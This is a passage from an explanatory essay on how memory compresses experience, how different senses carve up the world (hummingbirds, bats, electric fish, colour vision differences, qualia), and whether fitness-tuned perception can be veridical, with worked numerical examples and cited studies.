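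*D*(*R*) = 4 × 2^(−2*R*).

Storing half a bit per lizard, which is possible if she stores several lizards together, reduces the error to 2. One bit reduces it to 1, and two bits reduce it to 0.25. The first bit removes far more error than the second, so a person with many things to remember may do better to store a little about each. Even if she stores nothing about a lizard, knowing about lizards in general keeps her from guessing that it was three metres long.

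The theory doesn't determine which errors matter, so someone has to choose the measure of distortion. A biologist who measures lizards would choose differently from a hiker who only wants to recognise the species.

### Why a biased memory can be more accurate

*Towards a Generalized Bayesian Model of Reconstructive Memory* describes a task by Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues in which participants saw a picture of a fish and later recalled its width. In tasks like this, people's answers drift towards the middle of the category. Huttenlocher's category adjustment model explains this common bias as a sensible use of limited information. According to the model, people combine an inexact memory of the item with their knowledge of the category, and give more weight to whichever is more reliable.

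Let *m* be the remembered size and *N* the variance of its error. Let *μ* be the category's mean and *V* its variance. The best estimate is

*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *μ*, where *w* = *V*/(*V* + *N*).

Suppose the hiker's memory trace gives a length of 14, with an error variance of 4, and the category has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. Then *w* = 4/8 = 0.5, and her best answer is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. If she had a better look and the error variance is only 1, then *w* = 4/5 = 0.8, and her best answer is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.2, which is closer to the trace because the trace is more precise.

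This correction biases her answers, but it makes them more accurate on average. If she reported the trace unchanged, her average squared error would be *N*, or 4. With the correction, it is *VN*/(*V* + *N*) = 16/8 = 2. For the better look, the correction lowers the error from 1 to 0.8. The noisier trace carries half a bit of information about the length, so 2 is also the lowest average squared error that rate-distortion theory allows.

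This correction helps people remember ordinary things but makes them worse at remembering unusual ones. For a lizard whose true length is *T*, the expected squared error after correction is 1 + (*T* − 10)²/4. That is 1 for a typical lizard of 10 centimetres and 5 for one of 14. Without correction, it is 4 for both. The correction increases the expected error only for lizards more than about 3.5 centimetres from the mean, roughly one in twelve.

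Suppose her companion also has a trace of 14 with an error variance of 4, but the lizards he knows have a mean length of 18, with a variance of 4. His best answer is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 18 = 16. They stored the same information about the same animal, yet the lengths they remember differ by four centimetres. Both used the formula correctly, but the lizards he knows are not typical of this trail. If he used the formula for all the lizards here, his average squared error would be 18, compared with 4 if he relied on the trace alone.

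Leonard Carmichael and colleagues (1932) showed two groups the same ambiguous drawings, such as two circles joined by a line. They told one group that this drawing showed eyeglasses and the other that it showed a dumbbell. When redrawing it from memory, each group tended to make it look more like the object it had been told about. Categories that people acquire with their language seem to affect memory too. *Categorical perception as inference under uncertainty* notes that the category adjustment model accounts for effects of colour categories in speakers of several languages.

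Researchers still dispute whether the model correctly explains the bias (*Central tendency biases must be accounted for to consistently capture Bayesian cue combination in continuous response data*). Duffy and Smith (2018), in *On the Category Adjustment Model*, re-examined Huttenlocher's experiments from 2000 and argued that judgments drift towards the items people saw most recently, not towards the middle of the category. The two effects are hard to tell apart because the last few items in a random sequence usually average close to the middle. The arithmetic above shows that drifting towards the category mean would be useful, but it doesn't show that people do it for this reason.

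### Models of what to store

The category adjustment model explains how best to use a noisy trace, but not why the hiker stored the lizard's length rather than its number of toes. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, try to explain both storage and recall with one principle they call semantic compression. They assume the brain has a generative model, a learned model of how hidden causes produce what we observe. A hidden cause might be the topic of a conversation or the kind of room someone is in. Memory stores the likely causes, and recall uses them to generate plausible details.

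When a computer compresses an image too far, the image breaks up into square blocks. A person who has forgotten most of an office instead remembers an ordinary office, perhaps with the wrong chair. If memory stores causes, the errors that matter are those that change the cause. We should then expect the second kind of error, because replacing one typical chair with another leaves the cause ("office") unchanged.

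Nagy and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks that squeeze an input into a small set of numbers and then rebuild the input from them. Each network learns to minimise

distortion + *β* × rate,

so a higher *β* forces it to store less. They trained one network on chess positions and used the amount of training to stand for a player's experience. More training greatly improved its reconstruction of positions from real games, and did much less for shuffled ones, as with human players.

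Another network learned from Wikipedia and then received Roediger and McDermott's word lists. It produced the missing words about as often as the listed ones. Nagy and colleagues had chosen *β* to produce this match, so it is not evidence for the theory. More informatively, when they raised *β*, recall of the listed words fell steadily, while recall of the missing words first rose and only later fell to almost nothing. Human recall changes in a similar way over time. Michael Toglia and colleagues (1999) found that recall of the listed words dropped sharply over three weeks while recall of the missing words barely changed, and John Seamon and colleagues (2002) found that after two months people recalled almost none of the missing words either.

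Older models can explain why people fill gaps with typical details. One of them has separate routes for specific memories and general knowledge. Only the specific route weakens when capacity falls, so the model would need a further assumption to explain why people eventually lose the gist too. Semantic compression predicts both the loss of detail and the later loss of gist from a single store that shrinks. But the experiments on delay came before the theory, which fits the shape of their results but can't determine how many weeks correspond to a given rise in *β*.

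*A compressed code for memory discrimination* (2025) provides some more direct evidence. It compared the compressibility of each picture people had studied with the errors they made. People more often mistook a similar picture for the original when the original could be compressed more. This is a correlation across pictures, which may also differ in other ways.

### Storing the surprises

*From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) treats memory as a store of what prior knowledge cannot supply. Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, use a similar idea to model how the brain might do this. In their example, someone sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest. The forest is much like other forests, so the hippocampus, a brain structure needed to form new memories of events, can record it as a concept. The hippocampus records the animal in sensory detail because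 existing knowledge predicts it poorly.

During rest, the hippocampus replays its records of events, and this replay trains a generative network in the cortex. As the network gets better at rebuilding an event, the original record becomes less necessary. This would explain why patients with hippocampal damage often remember the distant past better than recent events, and why many of them have trouble imagining new scenes. However, simulations of this process didn't include decay, deletion or a limit on the hippocampal store, so they can't show which records would be lost first if the store filled up.

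Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, extend the model to stories. The simulated hippocampus stores a list of numbers representing the gist of each story, and the passages that are most surprising given that gist. A language model rebuilds the story from these, then trains on the rebuilt version rather than the original, so its later memories approximate a version that was already approximate. The stories it recalls drift towards what it expects, much as the stories people recall do.

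A related simulation, *GENESIS* (2025), reduced the capacity for storing pictures of coloured digits, and the retrieved digits had distorted shapes and colours. These simulations do not show that the brain stores memories in the same form. A language model is also trained on far more text than any person reads, so its predictions may differ from the expectations of the people it is supposed to represent.

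The newer models also make a prediction that conflicts with category adjustment. Under the formula above, a trace of 20 centimetres would shift to 15, because the pull grows with distance from the mean. In Spens and Burgess's models, a lizard that long might be surprising enough for the hippocampus to record its length in detail, in which case the hiker should remember its length better than that of a slightly large lizard. An experiment could test this by making one feature of an object increasingly unusual while controlling how long people look at it.

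The theory implies that people with different knowledge should make different errors, but Nagy and colleagues compared average human results with networks that had all learned from one collection of text, games or drawings. Researchers could also test the theory by measuring what each person expects before an event and checking whether those expectations predict that person's mistakes afterwards.

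## How do different senses produce different models of the same world?

The hiker and her companion remembered the lizard differently but saw it with similar vision, while a tick in the grass beside the trail has no eyes. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) used ticks to explain what he called an Umwelt, the world as an organism senses it and acts in it.

In Uexküll's account, a tick climbs to the top of a blade of grass, guided by its skin's sensitivity to light. It waits until it smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals release, and then it lets go. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a spot with little hair and begins to feed. Each signal leads to an action that puts the tick in a position to receive the next signal. A deer and a dog that give off the same smell, and are equally warm and hairy, are the same thing in the tick's Umwelt. This account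 oversimplifies the biology. Ticks also respond to carbon dioxide, and they usually cling to a passing animal rather than drop onto it. But they seem to manage with very few distinctions.

Uexküll used another word, *Umgebung*, for an animal's surroundings as a human observer sees them. The observer has an Umwelt too, so the observer's description is also selective. The philosopher Josef Pieper objected that people are not confined to an Umwelt as animals are, because they can reason about what lies beyond their senses. The hiker can't see ultraviolet light, but she knows about it because instruments convert it into something she can see. So her senses limit what she can tell apart unaided much more than what she can find out.

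### Ultraviolet, echoes and electric fields

Birds have four types of cone, one of which responds to ultraviolet or violet light. A fourth type gives an animal more colours only if its brain compares that cone's signals with those of the others. *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors* (Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues, 2020) tested this in hummingbirds using nonspectral colours, which no single wavelength can produce because they mainly stimulate cones whose sensitivities are not next to each other in the spectrum. People see one such colour, purple, which stimulates the long- and short-wavelength cones much more than the medium-wavelength ones. With four cone types there could be five, including ultraviolet-plus-green and ultraviolet-plus-red.

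The researchers tested wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in Colorado using two tubes about a metre apart, each of which could mix ultraviolet, blue, green and red light. They put a saucer of sugar water beside one tube and a saucer of plain water beside the other. The birds had to learn which colour went with the sugar, and the researchers swapped the positions after every trial so the birds couldn't rely on location. Over three summers they ran 19 experiments, 13 of them on nonspectral colours, and recorded over 6,000 visits. The birds learned to tell apart a variety of these colours, including two different mixtures of ultraviolet and red. They chose correctly even when the two colours looked the same to the researchers, according to National Geographic. Nobody knows how many individual birds took part in each experiment, so the visits can't all be counted as independent tests.

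Ordinary laboratory screens would not have revealed this ability because they don't emit ultraviolet. *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance* describes birds and people as similar in their ability to perceive colour, but notes that most experimental set-ups can't easily include ultraviolet. Work on fish gives some independent evidence that animals use all four receptors. *Ultraviolet vision in anemonefish improves colour discrimination* compared the fishes' choices with the predictions of a four-cone model and of four models that each left out one cone type, and only the four-cone model fitted.

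People see much finer detail than hummingbirds. Benjamin Goller and colleagues (2019) found that Anna's hummingbirds can make out five or six pairs of dark and light stripes per degree of the visual field. A person with normal eyesight can make out at least 30, and so could read a sign from a distance where a hummingbird would see only a grey patch.

An echolocating bat calls and listens for the echo, which comes back after a delay of 2*d*/*c*, where *d* is the distance to the object and *c* the speed of sound. In experiments by James Simmons (1973), big brown bats learned to go to the nearer of two targets, and could do so when the distances differed by little more than a centimetre. A difference of 1.2 centimetres changes the delay by

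2 × 0.012 m ÷ 343 m/s ≈ 0.00007 s,

or 70 millionths of a second. Simmons later reported far finer discrimination using artificial echoes, but other researchers dispute it. Echolocation works in complete darkness, where the hiker's eyes are useless. But a printed page and a blank one return practically the same echo, and the range is short. Shelley Kick (1982) found that a big brown bat could detect a ball about two centimetres wide from no more than about five metres away.

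The African fish *Gymnarchus niloticus* surrounds itself with a weak electric field, which objects distort if they conduct electricity better or worse than the water. Hans Lissmann and Kenneth Machin (1958) trained one to distinguish porous pots by their contents, and it could detect a thin glass rod inside a pot that looked no different from the outside. A person would have to open the pot to find the rod. But a person can tell a red pot from a green one across a room. The fish's electric sense works only at short range, because the field fades quickly with distance, and it can't detect paint that doesn't change how a pot conducts.

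### Why no observer's distinctions need contain another's

These senses respond to different kinds of signal, but two observers who sense the same kind can also each detect differences that the other misses. The perceiver with two receptors gave the same responses to the lights (3, 4, 3) and (4, 2, 4). An observer with a single receptor that weights the three bands by (1, 1, 0) can tell them apart, because its response is 3 + 4 = 7 to the first light and 4 + 2 = 6 to the second.

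The new observer also misses differences that the first perceiver detects. Its receptor ignores the third band, so it responds with 7 to both (3, 4, 3) and (3, 4, 5). The first perceiver's second receptor responds to them with 10 and 14. Each observer therefore has metamers that the other can distinguish, even though the first perceiver has twice as many receptors.

In general, observer A can make every distinction that observer B makes only if each of B's receptors is a weighted sum of A's. In this example, a receptor with weights (1, 1, 0) would have to be a weighted sum of receptors with weights (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The third band must have a weight of zero, so the sum can't include any of the second receptor. Matching the first band then requires half of the first receptor, which gives (1, 0.5, 0) and is wrong in the middle band. The same test applies to a hummingbird's four cones.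 Unless weighted sums of their sensitivities exactly reproduce those of all three human cones, some lights that match for the bird must differ for people, although the difference may be too small to notice.

Some birds have a cone tuned to ultraviolet, while others have one tuned to violet. According to calculations in *Ultraviolet vision in birds*, birds with the ultraviolet cone could distinguish narrow-band lights at wavelengths as short as 320 nanometres, whereas those with the violet cone could distinguish none below 361. At 420 nanometres, however, the birds with the violet cone could detect slightly smaller differences.

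### Differences among people

About 8% of men of European descent have an inherited colour deficiency, most often anomalous trichromacy, in which one of the three cone types has an altered sensitivity (Doron, Sterkin and colleagues, 2019, *Spatial visual function in anomalous trichromats*). The word "deficiency" is only partly right. An altered cone gives a person different metamers (physically different lights that look the same), so some colours that match for most people should look different to an anomalous trichromat. Jenny Bosten and colleagues (2005) calculated a set of such colours and found that anomalous trichromats saw differences among them that people with ordinary colour vision could not. Doron and colleagues also found that anomalous trichromats had sharper sight, better contrast sensitivity and finer binocular depth perception, though other laboratories would need to repeat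 that comparison before anyone relied on it.

Dichromats, who have only two working cone types, lose distinctions without gaining new ones, since to a first approximation any two lights that look the same to an ordinary observer also look the same to them. In *Color constancy for daylight illumination changes in anomalous trichromats and dichromats*, both groups needed larger changes than other people to notice that the lighting had become redder or greener, but did about as well as others when it became bluer.

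Such a difference can be hard to discover in conversation. *The Demands of Geometry on Color Vision* notes that dichromats, who are missing one cone type, use the words "red" and "green" for what they see, and that rods may help them do so. They might also recover part of the missing information by comparing glances under different light. According to *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?*, natural light varies so much with direction that most pairs of surfaces that match under a single light can be told apart.

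People with ordinary cones can disagree about colours too. In 2015 a photograph of a blue and black striped dress spread across the internet because some people saw the dress as white and gold. Rosa Lafer-Sousa, Katherine Hermann and Bevil Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to describe its colours, and 57% said blue and black, 30% white and gold, and 11% blue and brown.

In Smithsonian magazine's *Do we see the same colors as others?*, the neuroscientist Andreas Bartels gives the usual explanation, which is that the brain calculates the lighting, and different brains calculate it differently. Suppose the lighter stripes send the eye 40 units of long-wavelength light, 40 of medium and 60 of short. Under white light with 100 units in each band, the cloth must reflect 40%, 40% and 60%, which makes it blue. In bluish shade with 50, 50 and 75 units, it must reflect 80% of each, which makes it white.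 The photograph gives few clues to the lighting, so viewers rely on assumptions.

Pascal Wallisch (2017) surveyed more than 13,000 people online. About four in five of those who thought the dress was in shadow saw white and gold, compared with about half of those who did not. This fits the explanation that assumptions about lighting affect the colours people see, but people who saw white and gold may have concluded afterwards that the dress was in shadow. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues have better evidence that the assumption comes first. When they put the dress into scenes with obvious lighting, most people reported the colours that the lighting implied.

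### What people blind from birth know about colour

People blind from birth have never seen colour but can still know a good deal about it. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted adults for the colours of common objects, then asked them to reason about colour. The blind adults were less likely to say "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But they were as likely as the sighted adults to infer that two bananas or two stop signs would have the same colour, and that two cars might well not. Both groups made similar inferences about objects they had never heard of and gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. The blind adults had apparently found it harder to learn the colours of particular objects from conversation than to understand why objects have the colours they do.

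Blind people can also learn how colours relate to one another. Gloria Marmor (1978) asked people to judge how similar pairs of colour names were. The judgments of people blind from birth placed the names in roughly the same circle as sighted people's judgments did. Later studies found more variation among blind people. Even so, someone can evidently know that orange is closer to red than to blue without having seen any of these colours.

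Brain scans suggest that sighted people have a second source of this knowledge. Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues (2020) found that an area towards the front of the temporal lobe represented the colours of fruits and vegetables in both blind and sighted people. Areas involved in seeing colour represented these colours only in sighted people.

### What the bat's distinctions leave out

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked whether anyone could know a bat's experience from facts like those Simmons measured. Nagel assumed that bats have experience, so there is something it is like to be one. The hiker can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but that only tells her what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does. Anyone, whatever their senses, could in principle understand the physics of an echo, but Nagel thought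 that understanding an experience requires a point of view similar enough to that of the creature having it. He concluded that nobody yet understood how a physical account could include the bat's point of view, but he did not conclude that the mind is non-physical.

Daniel Dennett and others reply that Nagel gave up too early. Experiments can establish what a bat notices, confuses, remembers and avoids, and each result rules out some ideas about its experience. If the bat cannot distinguish two echoes, for example, it presumably doesn't experience them as different. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, so echolocation is not entirely foreign to humans. The dispute is about whether anything would be left to know once the experiments were complete.

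The same problem arises between two people who can tell apart exactly the same colours. John Locke imagined in 1690 that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. In the philosopher Keith Allen's version (*Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*), one person sees a tomato the way another sees fresh grass, and vice versa. Both learned to call tomatoes red, so they use the same words and stop at the same traffic lights. If the swap preserves every difference between colours, no test of what they can tell apart will reveal it.

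One reply is that such a swap would be detectable, because colours are not arranged symmetrically. The strongest yellow is much lighter than the strongest blue, so someone whose yellow and blue experiences were swapped, with nothing else changed, should find bright yellow paint dark. Experiments can test whether colours are arranged unevenly enough to rule out every swap.

### Matching colours without their names

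In *Is my “red” your “red”?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected judgments of how similar colours look and asked whether they could match one group's colours with another's using only those judgments. Earlier comparisons had assumed the answer to Locke's question by matching one person's red with the other's in advance.

Three colours are enough to show how this works. Suppose one person's judgments put red and orange 2 units apart, orange and blue 4, and red and blue 5. A second person's judgments give the same three distances, but the colours are unlabelled. Only one way of pairing the two sets of colours makes all the distances agree. Swapping red and orange, for example, makes both distances to blue wrong by 1. But if red and orange had both been 5 units from blue, the distances could not have ruled out that swap.

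With more colours, the aim is to find the pairing *π* that makes

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′_π(i)π(j))²

as small as possible, where *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* for one group, and *D*′ gives the distances for the other. The actual method allows partial pairings, so a colour can correspond to several others with different probabilities. The researchers check against the true colours only afterwards.

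Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs if each colour is also compared with itself. The participants were 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, mostly red-green deficiencies. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers combined the ratings of 128 people at a time and compared one such group with another. They repeated each comparison with 20 random selections of people.

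| Groups compared | Correlation of distances (one example) | Best match was the same colour | Same colour among the five best matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Atypical and atypical | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical and atypical | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Between two groups with typical vision, the best match was exactly right only about half the time, but most errors were small. This is strong evidence against a wholesale swap of red and green between the groups, provided that the ratings reflect how colours look. Between typical and atypical groups, matching nearly failed, although the distances were still fairly well correlated. For the atypical groups, reds and greens lay close together, and this local difference was probably enough to disrupt the whole match. The low score therefore doesn't mean that all 93 colours look different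 to people with atypical vision.

The result is about groups. The 128 participants rated at most 162 pairs each, so a pair received fewer than five ratings on average, mostly from different people. Averaging these ratings could hide a few participants with unusual colour experience. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person. Individuals may well vary more than the groups did. In Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026), Naotsugu Tsuchiya, one of the study's senior researchers, describes some people whose colour vision falls between the typical and atypical forms.

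### Whether the same structure means the same experience

Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary, but not sufficient, for two people to have the same experience. Allen argues that it is not sufficient because two sets of experiences could stand in the same relations and still differ in what they are like, as Locke imagined. Marmor's blind participants reproduced much of the structure of colour without seeing any colours. They worked from names, whereas Kawakita's participants looked at the colours. But sighted people also know how the names relate and, as Kawakita and colleagues accept, may draw on that knowledge when they rate what they see.

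The early stages of vision may explain the ratings equally well. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia?*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) point out that models of basic colour signals account well for similarity judgments. Two people with similar cones and similar neural wiring behind them should judge similarity alike, whatever their experience is like. Bosten and Franklin were responding to a study by Yusuke Moriguchi, Tsuchiya and colleagues, which found that colour similarity judgments had a similar structure in young children and adults, with small changes as children grew up.

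Bosten and Franklin showed that noise could produce those changes. They simulated children by taking real adults' ratings, making between 5% and 20% of them random, with more for younger ages, and adding scatter to the rest. The simulated children showed the same trends as the real ones. When the adult rating is at the bottom of the four-point scale, errors can only raise it, so the children's average rises even if they see the colours exactly as adults do. This undermines the claim that colour experience changes with age, though not the broader similarity between children and adults.

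Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that Bannert and Bartels recorded the brain activity of 15 people as they looked at red, green and yellow rings, and could use other people's responses to predict which colour a person was seeing. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, they aligned the brains using only scans made with black-and-white patterns, so the alignment did not create the match in colour responses. But Bartels says the findings can't answer how it feels to see red.

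Some philosophers hold that an experience of red is nothing more than its place among all the other colour experiences, so two people whose colour experiences have the same structure necessarily have the same experiences. Infobae quotes Holger Lyre, of the University of Magdeburg, as saying that each experience depends on all the others. This view dissolves Locke's puzzle, but Allen points out that a change in one colour alters every other colour's relation to it, so two people whose experiences of red differ must also experience blue differently. Since no two people are likely to have exactly the same structure, defenders of this view need to explain how close two structures must be for the experiences to count as the same.

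## Can a partial representation be true?

The hiker's impression of a lizard on a leaf leaves out most of the animal, but it is still true if a lizard is there. Most vision scientists think everyday perceptions are usually true in this sense. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks they almost never are. He argues that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones, so what we see resembles the world about as much as the icons on a computer screen resemble the circuits inside.

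### What perception might get right

Direct realists hold that the hiker is aware of the lizard itself, not an inner picture of it. The psychologist James Gibson and the philosopher John Searle defended versions of this view. It easily explains how perception can be partial, since someone who sees only the front of a house still sees the house. Error is harder to explain. If the hiker hallucinates a lizard, her experience may feel just like a real sighting, although there is no lizard to be aware of. Some direct realists reply that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of state that people can't always tell apart.

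Indirect realists think the hiker is aware of the lizard through an internal representation that the lizard causes. They can treat a hallucination as the same sort of representation with an abnormal cause, but they have to explain what a representation has in common with the thing it represents. John Locke answered that our ideas of shape, size and motion resemble properties of the object, while our ideas of colour and smell do not, as Hoffman and Prakash (2014) recount in *Objects of consciousness*. Piccari (2025) defends an indirect realism without any such correspondence in *Perception, Representation, and Epistemic Reference*. He argues that perception gives us indirect knowledge of real things even though the brain evolved mainly for survival rather than to produce a true image of them.

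On structural accounts, a perception can be accurate about the relations between things without resembling the things. An underground map, for example, gets the order of the stations right and the distances wrong. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure a homomorphism. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of loudness. The loudness of a 3,000-hertz tone grows as the sound pressure raised to the power 0.67, so doubling the pressure makes the tone only about 1.6 times as loud, but a higher pressure still sounds louder. Colour vision preserves less of the order of wavelengths, because violet light looks more like red light than green light does, although violet and red are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. A perception can therefore be veridical (match the world) in one respect and not in another.

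According to Hoffman's interface theory, perceptions do not preserve the world's structure, except by accident. Hoffman and Prakash compare perception to a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon in the corner of the screen lets someone open or delete a file, but the file is not blue, rectangular or in the corner. They think space and time are like the screen, and lizards and cliffs are like icons. Someone who believes this should still keep away from cliffs, just as she should not drag an important file to the trash. In *Interfacing consciousness*, Prentner and Hoffman (2024) say the probability that an apple someone sees is really there, independently of how anyone observes it, is "almost certainly zero".

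### A perceiver with two signals

Suppose an animal drinks from pools with four equally common water levels. The lowest leaves it thirsty and the highest may drown it. From the lowest level to the highest, the animal's fitness, meaning its success at surviving and reproducing, is 1, 4, 4 and 1. The animal has only two signals, so each has to cover two levels.

If the signals keep the order of the levels, one covers the two lower levels and the other the two higher ones. Each then has an expected value of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, so the animal has no reason to prefer either. If one signal instead covers the two middle levels and the other covers the lowest and the highest, their expected values are 4 and 1. An animal with these tuned signals always knows where to drink, but it can't tell a nearly empty pool from an overflowing one.

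Both pairs of signals carry one bit of information, since each narrows four equally likely levels down to two. The tuned pair wins because it keeps the distinction that matters for drinking. Hoffman similarly claims, in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, that perceptions tuned to fitness beat veridical ones of equal complexity.

The amount of information can be a poor guide to its value. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, examined all 15 ways of grouping four equally likely states. For one task, a grouping that kept one bit allowed every answer to be correct, while another that kept 1.5 bits on average allowed only 75% to be correct, because it merged two states that needed different answers. But splitting a group further never lowered the best possible score, as long as the extra detail carried no penalty. An animal with four signals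 could drink just as well as the tuned animal and also know the water level.

Hoffman and Prakash argue that every bit of information an animal perceives takes energy and time, so selection favours animals that do without distinctions they don't need. This is a good argument for partial perception, but it doesn't explain why the remaining distinctions would be false.

### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

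In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two animals that use different strategies to choose between territories. Both have the same senses, and both know the payoff of every state of the world and how common each state is. The "Truth" animal finds the most probable state behind each signal and chooses the signal whose state has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" animal averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced each signal, weighted by their probability, and chooses the signal with the highest average.

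Suppose clean water pays 5, muddy water 4 and foul water 0. Behind one signal there is a 60% chance of clean water and a 40% chance of foul. Behind another there is a 60% chance of muddy water and a 40% chance of clean. The Truth animal treats the first pool as clean and the second as muddy, so it goes to the first and gets

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3

on average. The Fitness-only animal goes to the second and gets

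0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4.

The Fitness-only animal cannot do worse on average than the Truth animal, because it maximises the quantity that decides the contest. The theorem gives a minimum for how often it does strictly better when payoffs and prior probabilities vary at random. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents*, which adopts the theorem, gives this minimum as (|*X*| − 3)/(|*X*| − 1), where |*X*| is the number of perceptual states the animal can have, or 33% for four states, 78% for ten and 98% for a hundred. The Truth animals would then die out in an evolutionary contest.

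The theorem shows less than its name suggests. Both animals receive the same signals and use Bayes' rule to work out what state the world may be in, so the theorem compares two ways of choosing rather than two ways of perceiving. The Truth animal loses because it discards everything except its best guess. A third animal could keep track of all the possible states and their probabilities, and look up the payoffs only when it had to choose. It would make the same choices as the Fitness-only animal and know more about the world.

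### How rarely payoffs preserve the world's structure

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* bears more directly on what animals perceive. It describes a creature that sees only light and dark grey and feeds on some resource. If more of the resource is always better, the creature does best when lighter grey means more. If a medium amount is best, it does best seeing medium amounts as light grey and all other amounts as dark grey. Because the best way to perceive depends on the payoffs, Prakash and colleagues ask how often a payoff function (a rule that assigns a payoff to each state of the world) preserves the world's structure.

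They answer by counting payoff functions. With *n* states and *m* possible payoffs, there are *m*ⁿ. They leave out the (*m* − 1)ⁿ that never reach the highest payoff, because no strategy could do really well under them. For four water levels and four payoffs, that leaves 256 − 81 = 175 functions. Only 39 of these, or 22%, have payoffs that either never fall or never rise as the water level increases. The function 1, 4, 4, 1 is among the other 136. With ten levels and ten payoffs, the 22% drops to about one in 67,000, and the share approaches zero as the numbers of levels and payoffs grow.

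Three more theorems give similar results for other structures that matter for perceiving rearrangements of objects, rotations, and the probabilities of events. For example, with ten states arranged in a circle and ten payoffs, only ten of more than six billion functions preserve the circular structure. Prakash and colleagues conclude that natural selection almost surely makes our perceptions of all these structures non-veridical.

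This calculation gives every payoff function equal weight, including one under which 40 centimetres of water is ideal, 41 is fatal and 42 is ideal again. Prakash and colleagues defend equal weights as the only unbiased choice, and challenge anyone who prefers other weights to derive them from natural selection. Physics and physiology seem to offer a reason to prefer others, because a small change in the water level usually makes a small difference to an animal. Giving erratic functions less weight would raise the probability from almost zero, but it wouldn't make most payoffs preserve order. The function 1, 4, 4, 1 is smooth but doesn't preserve order, and the same is presumably true of the payoffs for salt and oxygen, which are both harmful in very small or very large amounts.

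Another objection is that many payoff functions nearly preserve the world's structure, so perceptions might be nearly true. Prakash and colleagues answer that these functions also nearly preserve countless structures that the world doesn't have. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks selection favors true perceptions. But a map that is nearly right about London is just as useful in London even if it is also nearly right about an imaginary city.

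Prakash and colleagues draw a conclusion about perceptions from theorems about payoff functions. To do this, they have to assume that a perception can preserve only what the payoffs behind it preserve. That assumption is plausible for an animal that uses a perception for one purpose.

### What changes with a second goal

Suppose the animal at the pools also fishes, and deeper water holds more fish. Fishing yields 0, 2, 4 and 6 at the four levels, from lowest to highest. With the order-keeping signals, the average yield is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for the two lower levels and (4 + 6)/2 = 5 for the two higher ones, so the animal knows where to go. With the tuned signals, the average is (2 + 4)/2 = 3 for the middle levels and (0 + 6)/2 = 3 for the extremes, so they don't help the animal choose where to fish.

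An animal that drinks once and fishes once, with one pool of each kind to choose from, gets 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 from order-keeping signals and 4 + 3 = 7 from tuned ones. If the fish were worth half as much, the tuned signals would do better, with 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 against 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. With three signals, one for the lowest level, one for the middle two and one for the highest, the animal would not have to choose, because it could find the best pools for both purposes while its signals kept the order of the levels.

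Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) argue in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that human perception has to serve many goals. A person may want a branch as firewood, a walking stick or a weapon, but it looks much the same to her each time. They tested the idea with simulated evolution, using a resource that came in 11 amounts. Each of 1,000 agents saw every amount as either red or green. In each generation the agents made 100 choices, and those with higher total payoffs left more offspring, which inherited their colour schemes with occasional random changes. A colour scheme counted as veridical if every amount below some cutoff was one colour and every amount above it was the other. Only about 1% of the possible schemes qualified.

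Berke and colleagues excluded every payoff function that only rose or only fell, because signals tuned to such a function would be veridical anyway. They ran each version 1,000 times, with 1,500 generations per run. A veridical scheme ended up most common in 8% of runs with one payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Far fewer functions were enough for veridical schemes to win if the functions differed sharply. In separate runs with two functions, veridical schemes won every time when the payoff curves overlapped by about 10%, and 91% of the time when they overlapped by about half. When the curves were nearly identical, tuned schemes won 90% of the time.

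This result undermines the inference from payoffs to perceptions in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. None of the payoff functions kept the order of the amounts, yet selection produced perceptions that did. When a perception serves many purposes, tuning it to any one of them makes it too much worse for the others. The same idea is part of the claim that neural networks converge on one model of reality.

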